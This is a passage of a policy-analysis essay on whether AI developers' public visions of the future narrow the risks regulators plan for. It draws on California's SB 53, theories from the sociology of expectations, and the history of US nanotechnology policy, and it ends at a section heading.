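# How company-promoted visions of AI futures shape which risks regulators consider

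## Company visions, official futures and the question of narrowing

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish accounts of the future they expect it to bring. Chief executives write essays about it, policy staff write papers, and both testify before legislatures. Officials absorb much of this, partly because the companies know things about their own systems that governments do not. A number of scholars and campaigners think that, as a result, officials come to plan for the future that companies describe and stop preparing for other futures that carry different risks. A sceptic can reply that companies and officials describe similar futures because they are looking at the same technology. Deciding between these positions requires some defined terms and a version of the claim precise enough to be proved wrong.

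### What a company vision is

A company vision is a developer's public account of the future its technology will bring. These visions vary widely in mood. Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, writes in *The Future is for Everyone* that people will have superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, within a few years, and is surprised that other developers talk so much about doom. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised in 2024 that everyone's life could be better than anyone's is now, which *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) treats as a moral warrant for whoever builds that future. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, maps the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), after an earlier essay on the benefits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he both promises benefits and warns of dangers, and Anthropic released a legislative proposal alongside it.

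Essays get the most readers, but other forms of communication are more directly connected to rulemaking. In 2023 Altman hosted a session for members of Congress at the US Capitol, with a live demonstration of ChatGPT, and then testified to a Senate committee. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* describes one senator at the hearing inviting him to tell the committee what rules to implement. The same essay counts thirteen technology chief executives among the 22 reported guests at a closed Senate meeting on AI that September. Replies to consultations are probably more useful to a researcher, since they respond to a particular draft. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) cites an analysis of 302 replies to the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which found several competing pictures of AI.

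### The official future

The term "official future" comes from scenario planning, the practice of testing plans against several described futures. *What If?* (Scearce and Fulton, 2004), a guide from the consultancy Global Business Network, uses it for a written statement of what a group already expects but usually leaves unsaid. For studying governments, it is useful to define the term slightly more loosely, as the one future an organisation takes for granted in its plans, whether or not anyone has written it down.

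Suppose a labour ministry sets its ten-year retraining budget assuming that AI will take over clerical work but not care work. That assumption could be built into the budget spreadsheet without anyone in the ministry ever having argued for it, yet the budget will fail if the assumption is wrong.

The UK Government's *Futures Toolkit* pictures possible futures as a cone. The line through its middle is what happens if current trends continue, and the cone widens over time because more futures become possible. An official future is one line in that cone. With AI, people disagree even about which line is the middle one. Amodei's forecast extends the trend described by "scaling laws", in which models become more capable as developers train them with more computing power. The same forecast looks like a sharp break to somebody extrapolating from employment figures.

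Official futures can form without any influence from companies, and governments had them long before AI developers existed. The specific worry is that a company's public vision becomes the future on which a government's plans are based, without this being stated.

### How a concern becomes a duty

A risk reaches a regulator in stages. Someone notices it, a text defines it, a measure determines whom the rule covers, and an agency is given responsibility for it. A possible future can drop out of consideration at any stage.

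Issues compete for officials' limited time. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews research on how an issue gets onto the policy agenda, meaning the problems officials are actively working on. The best-known account, by John Kingdon, describes separate streams of problems, proposed solutions and politics. An issue gets its chance when the three meet, often after a crisis. The literature uses the term "problem brokers" for people who work only on the problem stream, getting a matter recognised as a public problem without necessarily offering a remedy. Signé reports research that describes large technology companies as problem brokers that draw attention to the regulation of generative AI and away from the ethics of AI.

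Officials also do some of the filtering themselves, whatever companies do. Signé describes a study of social media and the US Congress in which public attention to AI led lawmakers' attention only when the public was discussing the economics. Public discussion of ethics had no such effect, even though lawmakers' interest in ethics was growing.

One can follow the later stages in a single law, California's SB 53, from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation. The legislature's findings name the concerns: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The law then defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

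- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

A model counts as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and developers with revenue above $500 million a year have heavier duties. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

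Each of these choices excludes some harms. The definition does not cover a model that wrongly denies benefits to 100,000 people, or one that contributes to 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents. Other laws may deal with those harms, so a gap in SB 53 does not establish a gap in California's planning. Every year, a state department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That list omits "catastrophic risk", so the review must consider whether the law still covers the right companies but need not consider whether it still covers the right dangers.

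### Narrowing as a claim in three links

Narrowing happens when planning leaves out a plausible future, or the risks specific to it, that officials would otherwise have considered. Planning here means something that can be inspected, such as a set of scenarios, a risk register, a statutory definition or a budget, not a minister's passing remark. The future must be plausible because nobody can plan for everything, and it is sensible to leave out far-fetched ones. A claim of narrowing compares what officials considered with what they would have considered if the company vision had not reached them.

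The claim then breaks into three links, all of which have to hold:

1. Omission: companies' visions leave out certain plausible futures.
2. Uptake: policy takes up those visions, gaps included.
3. Loss: futures drop out of planning that would otherwise have been there.

Omission is the easiest kind of narrowing to check, though visions that differ in mood can still leave out the same things. Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about almost everything a regulator would care about, yet both expect AI of extraordinary ability within a few years. They may well be right, but a government that read only these two would have no picture of a world where institutions take decades to absorb capable AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, compares fourteen prominent voices on AI and finds the same pattern: every American timeline falls within a decade, and twelve of the fourteen assume that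 a handful of people or institutions will decide what happens. This is one reader's classification, and it mixes company heads with academics, so it is only a lead to follow up. e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* describes another possible omission, a society that hands full control to automated systems that are far from perfect. The essay criticises popular fiction for this gap, and finding out whether company visions share it would require counting how many include such a society.

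A chief executive's presence at a meeting shows that the company had a chance to persuade officials, but not that they adopted its vision in what they wrote afterwards.

Loss is by far the hardest link to establish, because it depends on something that did not happen. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Cary Coglianese points out that anyone can observe lobbying, but finding influence requires estimating what regulators would have done without it. A before-and-after comparison, the obvious substitute for that estimate, can miss a real loss or suggest one that the essays did not cause. An agency that never planned for slow adoption of AI may have been about to start when the essays arrived, and an agency that dropped the idea may have done so because it lacked staff.

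Narrowing differs from regulatory capture, though critics often conflate the two. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, say capture occurs when a regulated industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Narrowing requires no intent and need not benefit the company. If an executive describes one future and officials believe it, the officials' planning can narrow even when everyone is acting in good faith.

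### Other reasons why the views might match

A government's plan may resemble a company's vision without the company having influenced it. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) warns that decades of research have found policy correlated with what an industry wanted, but few studies have shown that capture was the reason. Showing capture in AI policy would mean ruling out five other explanations: shared evidence, real events, independent experts, rivalry between states, and aims that officials already held and companies echoed.

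The simplest alternative explanation is that officials and companies draw on the same evidence. The research on scaling laws is public, and an official who studied it could independently arrive at something like Amodei's forecast. Real events are harder to separate from company influence than they first appear. Amodei writes that most policymakers were hard to talk out of a hands-off attitude until recent months, when the evidence became undeniable, and his main example is the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. By his account, an event persuaded policymakers after years of company warnings had achieved rather little. But Anthropic built the model and published findings about it, so officials received the company's interpretation along with news of the event.

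California's SB 53 may reflect the influence of independent experts. After vetoing an earlier, broader bill in 2024, the governor convened a working group on frontier models, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out that group's recommendations. Any match between the law and what some developers say might therefore have come about through the experts. But it is unclear how independent experts in this field can be. The *Oxford Political Review* essay notes that industry released 51 major machine-learning models in 2023 and academia 15, and argues that university researchers rely on companies for computing power.

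In the two remaining explanations, governments take the initiative. States have long feared falling behind their rivals in technology, and they would fear it over AI even if no executive had ever mentioned China. The same essay does describe company heads playing up China's abilities before a congressional subcommittee, but a firm that wants government contracts has good reason to describe the future in terms the government already favours. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* blames talk of artificial general intelligence for giving governments an excuse for inaction, but it also says that the US government under two presidents made itself the chief enabler of American AI firms. If that was policy from the start, some company visions repeat it. Comparing dates can help test this, because those visions would have appeared after the policy.

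### When a vision widens planning

A company can also draw officials' attention to a risk they had ignored. Amodei describes Anthropic as warning for years about biological weapons and autonomous misbehaviour by AI, and as helping to pass SB 53, which now names both. Amodei has a stake in this account, and other people had also raised these risks. Still, if officials would not have planned for loss of control without hearing about it from developers, then developers have widened the range of risks officials consider, by the same comparison that defines narrowing.

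Some critics would object that adding speculative risks to the debate draws attention away from present ones. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that putting hypothetical catastrophe at the centre of debate turns immediate questions about corporate accountability, lost jobs and biased algorithms into abstract puzzles. Since official attention is limited, this could be true, but it needs evidence that one concern actually displaced the other. The EU's AI Act, which *The Stories We Govern By* characterises as aimed at present harms more than speculative ones, fits this view poorly. An assessment should record both what a vision added to planning and what it removed.

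### What each kind of evidence can show

Political scientists have long dealt with this sort of problem, and *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) sorts their methods into three. Process-tracing follows a decision step by step through documents and interviews. It lets researchers weigh rival explanations, but an unrecorded meeting leaves a gap, which a careless researcher may take as proof that nothing happened. "Attributed influence" means asking participants or observers who had influence. This covers every channel of influence, but it measures perceptions of influence. "Preference attainment" compares the outcome with what each group wanted.

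A group can score well on preference attainment without lobbying. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where the Commission is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react before they lobby. Most studies miss such cases because they look only at groups that lobby. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) tries to fill this gap by surveying interest-group leaders in eight European polities, including some who hardly lobby.

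Dür's warning about timing applies most directly to narrowing. Political scientists call influence over what gets onto the agenda the second face of power, and it occurs before there is a proposal to lobby about. A researcher who starts from the published draft will therefore miss the futures that its drafters never considered.

| Kind of evidence | Omission | Uptake | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories of earlier technologies | Good, with the benefit of hindsight | Good where archives survive | Suggestive; AI may differ |
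| Comparing company and government texts | Good for the texts sampled | Shows a match, which all five rivals could explain | Very little |
| Tracing a rule through its drafts | Little | Strong if dates and drafts survive | Some, if a future present in an early draft later disappears |
| Interviews and surveys | Little | What participants believe happened | Recollections of options dropped, open to bias |
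| Experiments | None | Whether reading a vision changes people's judgements | Whether it shortens the list of futures people consider, in test conditions |
| Audit of governments' scenarios | None | Weak | Which futures are absent, without the reason |

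## Theories of how a public promise comes to bind officials

A company's account of the future has no legal force, and officials can ignore it. Anyone who thinks such accounts narrow planning has to explain how they constrain people who never agreed to them. Sociologists of technology have offered several explanations since the 1990s. Political scientists and economists explain the same behaviour in other ways, giving the visions themselves a much smaller role. Each theory predicts different evidence in the record, so researchers can, at least in principle, test them against one another.

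### From promise to requirement

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, propose looking at the future instead of into it, by studying what people do with a forecast now and setting aside whether it is right. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, define expectations as "real time representations of future technological situations and capabilities", and Alvial-Palavicino (2015) adopts this definition in *The Future as Practice*. On this view, stating an expectation is a kind of action. A scientist who tells a ministry that a new material will transform electronics is describing the future, but is also asking for money, recruiting colleagues and warning rivals.

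Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. In 1998 Van Lente and Arie Rip traced this process in the rise of membrane technology. A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. Membranes take salt out of seawater, clean the blood of kidney patients and separate gases. An engineer can spend a career on one of these uses without needing a name that covers them all.

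In the last decades of the twentieth century, many governments adopted explicit research and innovation policies and came to see technology as a source of growth. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes this shift as a strategic turn. A ministry that has announced support for strategic technologies needs technologies to support, which gives researchers a reason to make promises and to frame them in the ministry's terms.

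The umbrella term "membrane technology" then allowed people working on water, blood and gases to present themselves as one field with one future, as "nanotechnology" later did for parts of physics and chemistry. The vagueness of such a term is useful because, as Alvial-Palavicino explains, a broad promise and the specific promises beneath it support each other. A better dialysis filter counts as evidence that membranes in general have a future, and that expectation helps the next applicant, who may be working on natural gas, get a grant.

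Once a promise is public, people have to decide how to respond to it. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) quotes Van Lente's maxim that "by sketching a future, others will find reasons to participate". Doubters participate too. A chemical company that sees little promise in membranes still has to consider what happens if its competitors are right, and may start a small programme as insurance. The competitors notice the programme and take it as a sign that the company believes in membranes.

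Once enough people have positioned themselves, they share an agenda, a list of problems the field has to solve. Then "membranes could clean waste water cheaply" becomes "we need membranes that do not clog". In Borup and Konrad's general account, a vague picture of a possible world leads people to specify particular functions, and funders set up a protected space, typically money and a research project, in which to pursue them. The results prompt new promises, and the cycle repeats. Over several rounds, the technology may or may not catch up with the promise.

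By this stage the promise constrains officials through ordinary administration. The ministry has a budget line, a programme committee and a target date, so officials would have to justify stopping the programme but not continuing it.

The membrane technology case concerns research funding rather than regulation, but the same mechanism could affect which risks regulators plan for. A shared agenda consists of the problems that stand between the present and the promised future, so risks along that path get a programme and someone to run it, while those that would arise only if the technology developed differently get neither. This extends the theory beyond what the membrane case tests.

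### Binding without coming true

Most expectations do not come true, though enthusiasts for this approach sometimes make them sound all-powerful. Their favourite example is Moore's law, the 1960s prediction that microchips would keep growing more powerful at a steady exponential rate. Van Lente called it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers and investors believed it and acted accordingly. But Alvial-Palavicino points out that an association of chipmakers and researchers published forecasts every year and organised the industry around them. Most expectations lack that kind of support.

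Pollock and Williams object that talk of self-fulfilling prophecy encourages people to think any vision could come true with enough trusted backers, regardless of its content. They instead distinguish degrees of influence, using a typology that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie devised for economic theories. Some theories make no observable difference when people use them, others make some difference, and a few bring about what they describe. Using a theory can also make the world less like the theory.

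Under this typology, the narrowing claim requires only that a company's vision change what officials plan for. The vision can still turn out false, so a failed forecast does not show that the company had no influence. MacKenzie's last category fits warnings rather well. If a developer warns of an AI-designed pathogen and governments respond by securing laboratories, the warning may look mistaken because officials believed it and acted.

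Some expectations may also be harder to argue with than others. Brown and Michael cite Michael Mulkay's study of parliamentary debates on embryology, in which hopeful visions of the future seemed almost impossible to challenge. This suggests that legislators may scrutinise a promised cure less than a predicted harm, though the AI debate contains plenty of both.

### Graphene and the return journey

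In the membrane case, promises mainly influenced policy, but influence also runs the other way. Konrad and Alvial Palavicino (2016), in *Evolving Patterns of Anticipatory Governance*, use the phrase "governance of and by expectations" to describe how expectations help govern a technology while the institutions that govern it help shape those expectations. They study graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, which attracted large economic promises almost as soon as researchers isolated it in 2004.

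The European Union's main graphene programme is a clear example of governance *by* expectations. As part of their application for funding, its backers drew up a roadmap of graphene's most plausible future, gathering opinions through a website and at expert meetings. In Alvial-Palavicino's analysis, the roadmap also assigned roles to particular groups and gave the work legitimacy. The Graphene Flagship dates the preparatory project to 2011 and puts the programme that followed at €1 billion over ten years. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 126 academic and industrial partners and reports continued EU support.

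Governance *of* expectations is less obvious and probably more important for judging company influence. Alvial Palavicino, in *Hype and Anticipatory Governance in the Case of Graphene*, traces the promises partly to ordinary scientific habits such as publishing papers and applying for grants. Konrad and Böhle observe in *Socio-technical futures and the governance of innovation processes* that some funding schemes require applicants to define the prospects of their work. An official who reads a hopeful application may therefore be reading claims that the official's own form required. Institutions may also have to lower expectations. The Next Web (2022) described the Flagship's director, Kinaret, dealing with observers impatient for products, although innovations typically take five to seven decades to win a significant market share.

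Sometimes the government is the main promoter. Konrad and Böhle summarise research by Hielscher and Kivimaa on smart energy meters in the UK, where policymakers used expectations to justify the meters and sustained those expectations over the years by tying them to the energy goals of the time. A researcher who compared only the suppliers' brochures with the government's plans could easily have mistaken the direction of influence.

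The graphene case shows that expectations can help direct a billion euros in funding, but it is much weaker evidence that they narrow the range of options. To establish that, one would have to know which other materials, or which less exciting uses of graphene, the EU would have backed without the hype.

### Imaginaries and vanguard visions

Scholars call visions of the future shared by a whole country sociotechnical imaginaries. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy* defines them as "imagined forms of social life and social order" centred on innovative scientific and technological projects. Besides the technology, an imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live and who ought to be in charge.

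Jasanoff and Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might escape control and needed "containment". In South Korea the dominant imaginary was "atoms for development", which the state built into its scientific and political practices. The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

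If Jasanoff and Kim are right, an imaginary filters events and could narrow planning more thoroughly than any chief executive's essay. But in the nuclear case, the state rather than a company created much of the imaginary.

Sharing a vision does not settle policy either. Konrad and Böhle describe a study by Karhunmaa of energy policy in Finland, where national and city governments both pictured a carbon-neutral future. National policymakers wanted stable and predictable measures, while city policymakers wanted flexible ones. Finding the same goal in two documents is therefore not enough to show narrowing. The range of ways to reach that goal, and of things that might go wrong with them, must also have shrunk.

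Another study in the same collection offers a possible example of such shrinkage. Cozza and colleagues attended a Swedish trade show for welfare technologies, where companies and public bodies discussed the future of old age. Participants pictured elderly people in different ways but generally agreed that ageing would involve ever more technology. None of their pictures accounted for gender differences or Sweden's growing cultural diversity, and elderly people themselves were largely missing from the discussion.

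Stephen Hilgartner's term "vanguard vision" describes an earlier stage. In 2015, writing about synthetic biology, he used it for a future that a small group at the front of a field promotes and deliberately works to bring about before the wider public has accepted it. Most company visions of AI start this way. A vanguard vision becomes an imaginary only if institutions adopt it, and many are never adopted. The distinction lets researchers trace a vision's spread by comparing dates, since one that spread from a vanguard should appear in the vanguard's texts before official ones.

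Imaginaries are harder to test. *Methodological Pointers*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, recommends interpretive methods for studying them, which is reasonable if the aim is to understand what people mean. But a reader who expects an imaginary can find one in almost any national strategy. Scholars who apply the concept to AI texts would be more convincing if they said beforehand what a text without the imaginary would look like.

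### Explanations that need less from the vision

A sceptic could argue that company visions are simply information, since investors and regulators both want to hear what firms know about their own products. A firm that spends billions on data centres in line with its forecast loses money if the forecast is exaggerated, and investors can punish it for misleading them. On this view, an official who reads the forecast and concentrates on the future it describes has learned that other futures are less likely than they had thought, and loses nothing of value by leaving them out of the plan.

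This explanation works best for short-range claims, because anyone can check a forecast about next year's model. Pollock and Williams doubt that people can hold forecasters to account in the same way for distant predictions that depend on many technical uncertainties. They also quote Geels and Smit, who argue that promoters set initial promises high to attract sponsors and get onto agendas. Officials who treated visions as ordinary signals would therefore give much less weight to a company's picture of society in twenty years than to its account of what it is about to release.

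Another rival theory starts from officials' shortage of time. In 2006 Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed that lobbying works as a subsidy. Lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than trying to change opinions. They supply research, drafting and political intelligence so that these allies can do more of what they already wanted to do. On this theory, a company's vision of the future would serve as free staff work. It could still narrow planning, because officials would have figures and draft clauses for that future and only brief notes on the others. The remedy would be more staff, because the vision would have added to officials' resources without changing their views.

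Kingdon's account of problems, solutions and politics gives company visions the smallest role. Companies may publish them for years without effect until an accident or an election leads officials to take up the issue. Amodei's story of policymakers who ignored warnings until Claude Mythos Preview appeared is consistent with this account. The nuclear comparison fits less well, since the same accidents led to different responses. But Kingdon's theory mainly concerns when an issue gets attention, so a company's vision could still influence which responses officials then consider.

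| Theory | What a researcher should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to requirement | Loose promises turn into budgets and targets, which outlast the first promoters' enthusiasm | Officials drop the future as soon as its promoters do |
| Governance of and by expectations | Funders' questions shape promises, which shape later policy | Promises stay the same whatever funders ask for |
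| Sociotechnical imaginary | Countries respond to one event in line with the pictures they already held | Countries with different pictures respond alike |
| Vanguard vision | A future appears in a small group's texts first and in official texts later | Official texts contain it earlier |
| Ordinary signals | Officials discount firms with poor records and revise plans when evidence changes | Officials weigh cheap talk and costly commitments equally |
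| Information subsidy | Firms mainly help allies, and agencies with their own experts plan for more futures | Firms convert opponents, and well-staffed agencies plan just as narrowly |
| Kingdon's streams | Agendas move after crises and elections, however prominent the visions | Agendas follow new visions in quiet periods |

### Counting endorsements

Even if company visions are honest signals, officials can miscount them. Suppose an official gives a certain future a 20% chance, and three firms then endorse it. Suppose also that each firm is three times as likely to endorse that future if it is coming than if it is not.

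A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, each independent endorsement multiplies the odds by three:

0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, and 6.75 ÷ 7.75 ≈ 87%

Now suppose that all three firms are repeating one source, such as the same published forecast. The official has then received one piece of evidence, however many times it arrives:

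0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and 0.75 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 43%

How the official counts the endorsements could decide which other futures the ministry plans for. Suppose four alternatives also began at 20% each, the endorsements favour none of them over the others, and the ministry prepares for anything above 10%. If the official treats the endorsements as independent, each alternative falls to about 3% and the ministry prepares for none of them. If the official counts the shared source once, each falls only to about 14% and the ministry prepares for all four.

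An official can make the mistake of counting correlated forecasts as independent even when all three firms sincerely believe what they say. Two developers who trained different models and saw the same trend have some independent evidence, even if their staff read the same papers, so in real cases the right estimate will often fall between 43% and 87%. A firm that would endorse the future whether or not it was coming, because investors like to hear it, provides no evidence, and three such firms should leave the official's estimate at 20%.

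The arithmetic shows how large the error could be, but not that officials make it. They may discount everything companies tell them or rely on a single trusted adviser, and few of them multiply odds. An experiment could test whether officials make the error by showing them all the same three endorsements and telling only half of the officials that the endorsements share a source.

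## Nanotechnology: from self-replicating machines to particle toxicity

Nanotechnology is the study and engineering of structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Materials this small can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. In the 1980s the field's best-known promoter described machines that could rebuild the world atom by atom and might also destroy it. Twenty years later governments were spending billions of dollars on nanotechnology, and the risk they were planning for was lung damage from tiny particles. Governments and scientists promoted the vision more than firms did, so the case is only a partial guide to the effects of company visions. But it offers unusually direct evidence that a possible future can drop out of consideration, because one disappeared from a draft law.

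### Drexler's assemblers

In 1981 K. Eric Drexler, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a paper that scientists who could design protein molecules could use them to build molecular machines, which could then build better ones. His popular 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, described "assemblers", hypothetical machines the size of a protein or smaller that could build almost any object. Supporters call this way of building things molecular manufacturing.

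A single assembler would take far too long to make anything big enough to see, so assemblers would first have to copy themselves. Drexler supposed that each round of copying took 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings:

2^36 ≈ 68.7 billion assemblers

At that rate, the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, if they never ran out of material and had no instruction to stop. The scenario in which they turn the planet into copies of themselves is called "grey goo".

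*Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) describes how Drexler told Senator Al Gore's subcommittee in June 1992 that molecule-by-molecule control could make manufacturing cleaner and more efficient. Gore was enthusiastic, but many scientists were not, and one critic called the idea "nanoreligion". McCray still credits Drexler with bringing nanotechnology to policymakers' attention.

### Selling a national programme

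Mihail Roco, an engineer, turned that attention into a budget. He had joined the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, in 1990, and he wanted to rid nanotechnology of its exaggerated claims and make it a national priority. With the Cold War over, Congress was looking for science that would help American industry compete, and Japan had pledged some $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991. US agencies were spending $115 million a year by 1997. In March 1999 Roco presented a plan costing about $500 million to two White House officials, and it beat the competing proposals.

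Exaggerated claims returned as the campaign went on. Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, promised Congress a "golden new era". In January 2000 Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative and imagined storing the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. Congress approved about $465 million for the first year, 72% more than the year before.

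Science managers also forecast that the world market for nanotechnology goods would reach $1 trillion by 2015 and need two million workers. It would have been hard to hold anyone to this forecast, since people could not agree on which companies counted as "nanotechnology-enabled". The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), an official review of the programme, criticised "too much forecasting based on assumptions and guesswork".

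Firms did help, and one participant told McCray that vocal support from industry, especially the semiconductor business, was a critical factor in the summer of 2000. Chipmakers expected to reach the limits of existing methods and wanted a successor. But in a later essay, the physicist Richard Jones calls nanotechnology a "socio-political project" that arose from influences inside and outside science. That description fits the early history better than corporate persuasion does.

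It is also hard to say how much the vision itself contributed, because some lawmakers had more ordinary reasons to vote for the money. Senator Trent Lott liked the prospect of research facilities in states such as Mississippi, and Smalley pointed out that the programme would pay for individual scientists rather than one giant laboratory. Selin's *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) argues that speculative claims gave the field its legitimacy, and that people then redefined the word "nanotechnology" to cover nearer-term work so that the field could start producing results. "Membrane technology" had worked in a similar way as an umbrella term, though nanotechnology's promoters also had a founder whom they found awkward.

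### The study that dropped out of the bill

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that self-replicating machines could threaten humanity. McCray finds no direct evidence that his warning affected Congress that summer. Alarm grew later, with Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* in 2002 and press reports in April 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo.

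In a chapter of *Governing Future Technologies* (Kaiser, Kurath and colleagues, 2010), Arie Rip and Marloes van Amerom reconstruct what followed. They suspect that promoters worried more about public fear than the public worried about nanotechnology. In 2004 the ETC Group, a campaign organisation, searched the internet for references to the grey goo threat and found that most came from promoters and scientists worried about public misunderstanding. Promoters responded to the scenario by ridiculing it and the people who took it seriously.

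Smalley, meanwhile, attacked the idea of assemblers on scientific grounds. He argued that a machine placing atoms one by one would need something like fingers, which would be too fat to position individual atoms precisely and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that the proposal had never involved fingers of this kind, and that molecular assembly must be possible in principle because living cells do it all the time. Their final published exchange, in December 2003, was inconclusive, but many officials, businesses and scientists treated it as a win for Smalley.

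That autumn Congress was finishing a law to expand the programme. The House version required a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible and, if so, when it might arrive and what research it would need. The final text, US Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), instead required a study of "molecular self-assembly".

The two terms sound alike, but self-assembly means that molecules settle into a structure by themselves, as water does when it freezes into ice crystals. Nobody doubted that this was possible. It also becomes unreliable for complicated objects, because simple self-assembly cannot correct errors. If each joint independently has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, the share of objects with 5,000 joints that come out perfect is

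0.999^5000 ≈ 0.7%

A study confined to simple self-assembly would therefore have said very little about Drexler's machines.

The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, reported in 2004 that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to ask for the original study to be removed. The Alliance's president mocked the idea of a "devious cabal". This is the clearest case of firms trying to narrow what the government looked at, and what they wanted to exclude was an ambitious vision of their own field. The lobbying does not prove that the Alliance influenced the outcome, and scientists had also protested about the clause.

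However, another clause of the Act ordered a study of responsible development that had to cover self-replicating machines and their release into natural environments. So Congress still asked how to govern the machines, even though it had dropped the question of whether they could exist.

The National Research Council carried out both studies. In the feasibility study, its committee chose to consider the broader question anyway. It found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but lacked experimental demonstrations of many key ideas. The Council concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency that such manufacturing could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it favoured funding researchers who could produce experiments. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, welcomed this in a post headed *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for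 experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

Congress had asked about self-replicating machines, but the committee's analysis of responsible development was mostly about the toxicity of materials. The committee concentrated on health, safety and the environment, and said that ethical and social issues had not been central to its work.

### How particles became the accepted risk

Concern about particles began separately from concern about self-replicating machines, and at first it had little effect. Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), warned about nanotechnology in general terms in January 2002 and got very little response. That July the ETC Group proposed a halt to making new nanomaterials until people knew more about their effects, and in January 2003 it called for a moratorium on commercial production. Promoters denied that there was a problem. Although a Greenpeace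 UK report did not demand a moratorium, the president of the NanoBusiness Alliance called the report "industrial terrorism".

By 2004 this sort of warning had become respectable. Two teams had put carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, into the lungs of mice and rats and compared the effects with those of carbon black and quartz. Both concluded that the nanotubes had toxic properties unlike those of ordinary fine particles such as carbon black. In May 2004 a second reinsurer, Swiss Re, likened the risks of nanotubes to those of asbestos, and this time the warning drew a worldwide response. Rip and van Amerom treat the contrast between the two reinsurers as evidence that an intervention works only when the people debating the issue are ready for it. The asbestos comparison probably helped too, because insurers already knew what asbestos claims cost.

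That July, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a joint report the government had requested. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) claimed that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had wanted to "park" the controversy and that the plan had backfired. The report called for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, which its announcement described as "one small area of nanotechnologies". It dealt with self-replicating machines in an annex. Rip and van Amerom summarised the report as saying that grey goo was not worth researching because Drexler's ideas had turned out to be fiction.

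Rip and van Amerom explain the outcome with the metaphor of a landscape. Each public position makes some later moves easier and others harder, as valleys guide a walker, until a path becomes difficult to leave. Both critics and promoters changed their positions. The ETC Group, which had listed grey goo as a possible concern in 2003, denied in July 2004 ever having spoken of it, and Prince Charles disowned the idea the same month. Promoters accepted that particles might be dangerous. In 2003 Sherwood Boehlert, chair of the House science committee, dismissed the critics as people "on the extreme", but by 2005 he was calling for more money for risk research.

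Particles were also easier for institutions to deal with. Toxicologists can vary the dose and route of exposure and compare the results with a known hazard, and regulators can start from existing chemicals law. They had no equivalent procedure for self-replicating machines, which nobody could build.

Other risks besides grey goo also dropped out of the discussion. Early NSF workshops had discussed military uses, a new arms race and a gap between rich and poor countries. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote that molecular manufacturing no longer required autonomous self-replicating machines, and that military misuse was the more immediate threat. Journalists reported this as Drexler admitting that grey goo had been a fantasy. Few seem to have noticed the warning about military misuse, which did not depend on grey goo.

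Rip and van Amerom acknowledge that they relied partly on blogs, newsletters and their own experience in the field. Their evidence is good for establishing who said what and when, but weaker on what officials would have planned for if nobody had ridiculed Drexler.

### Revolutionary benefits, ordinary risks

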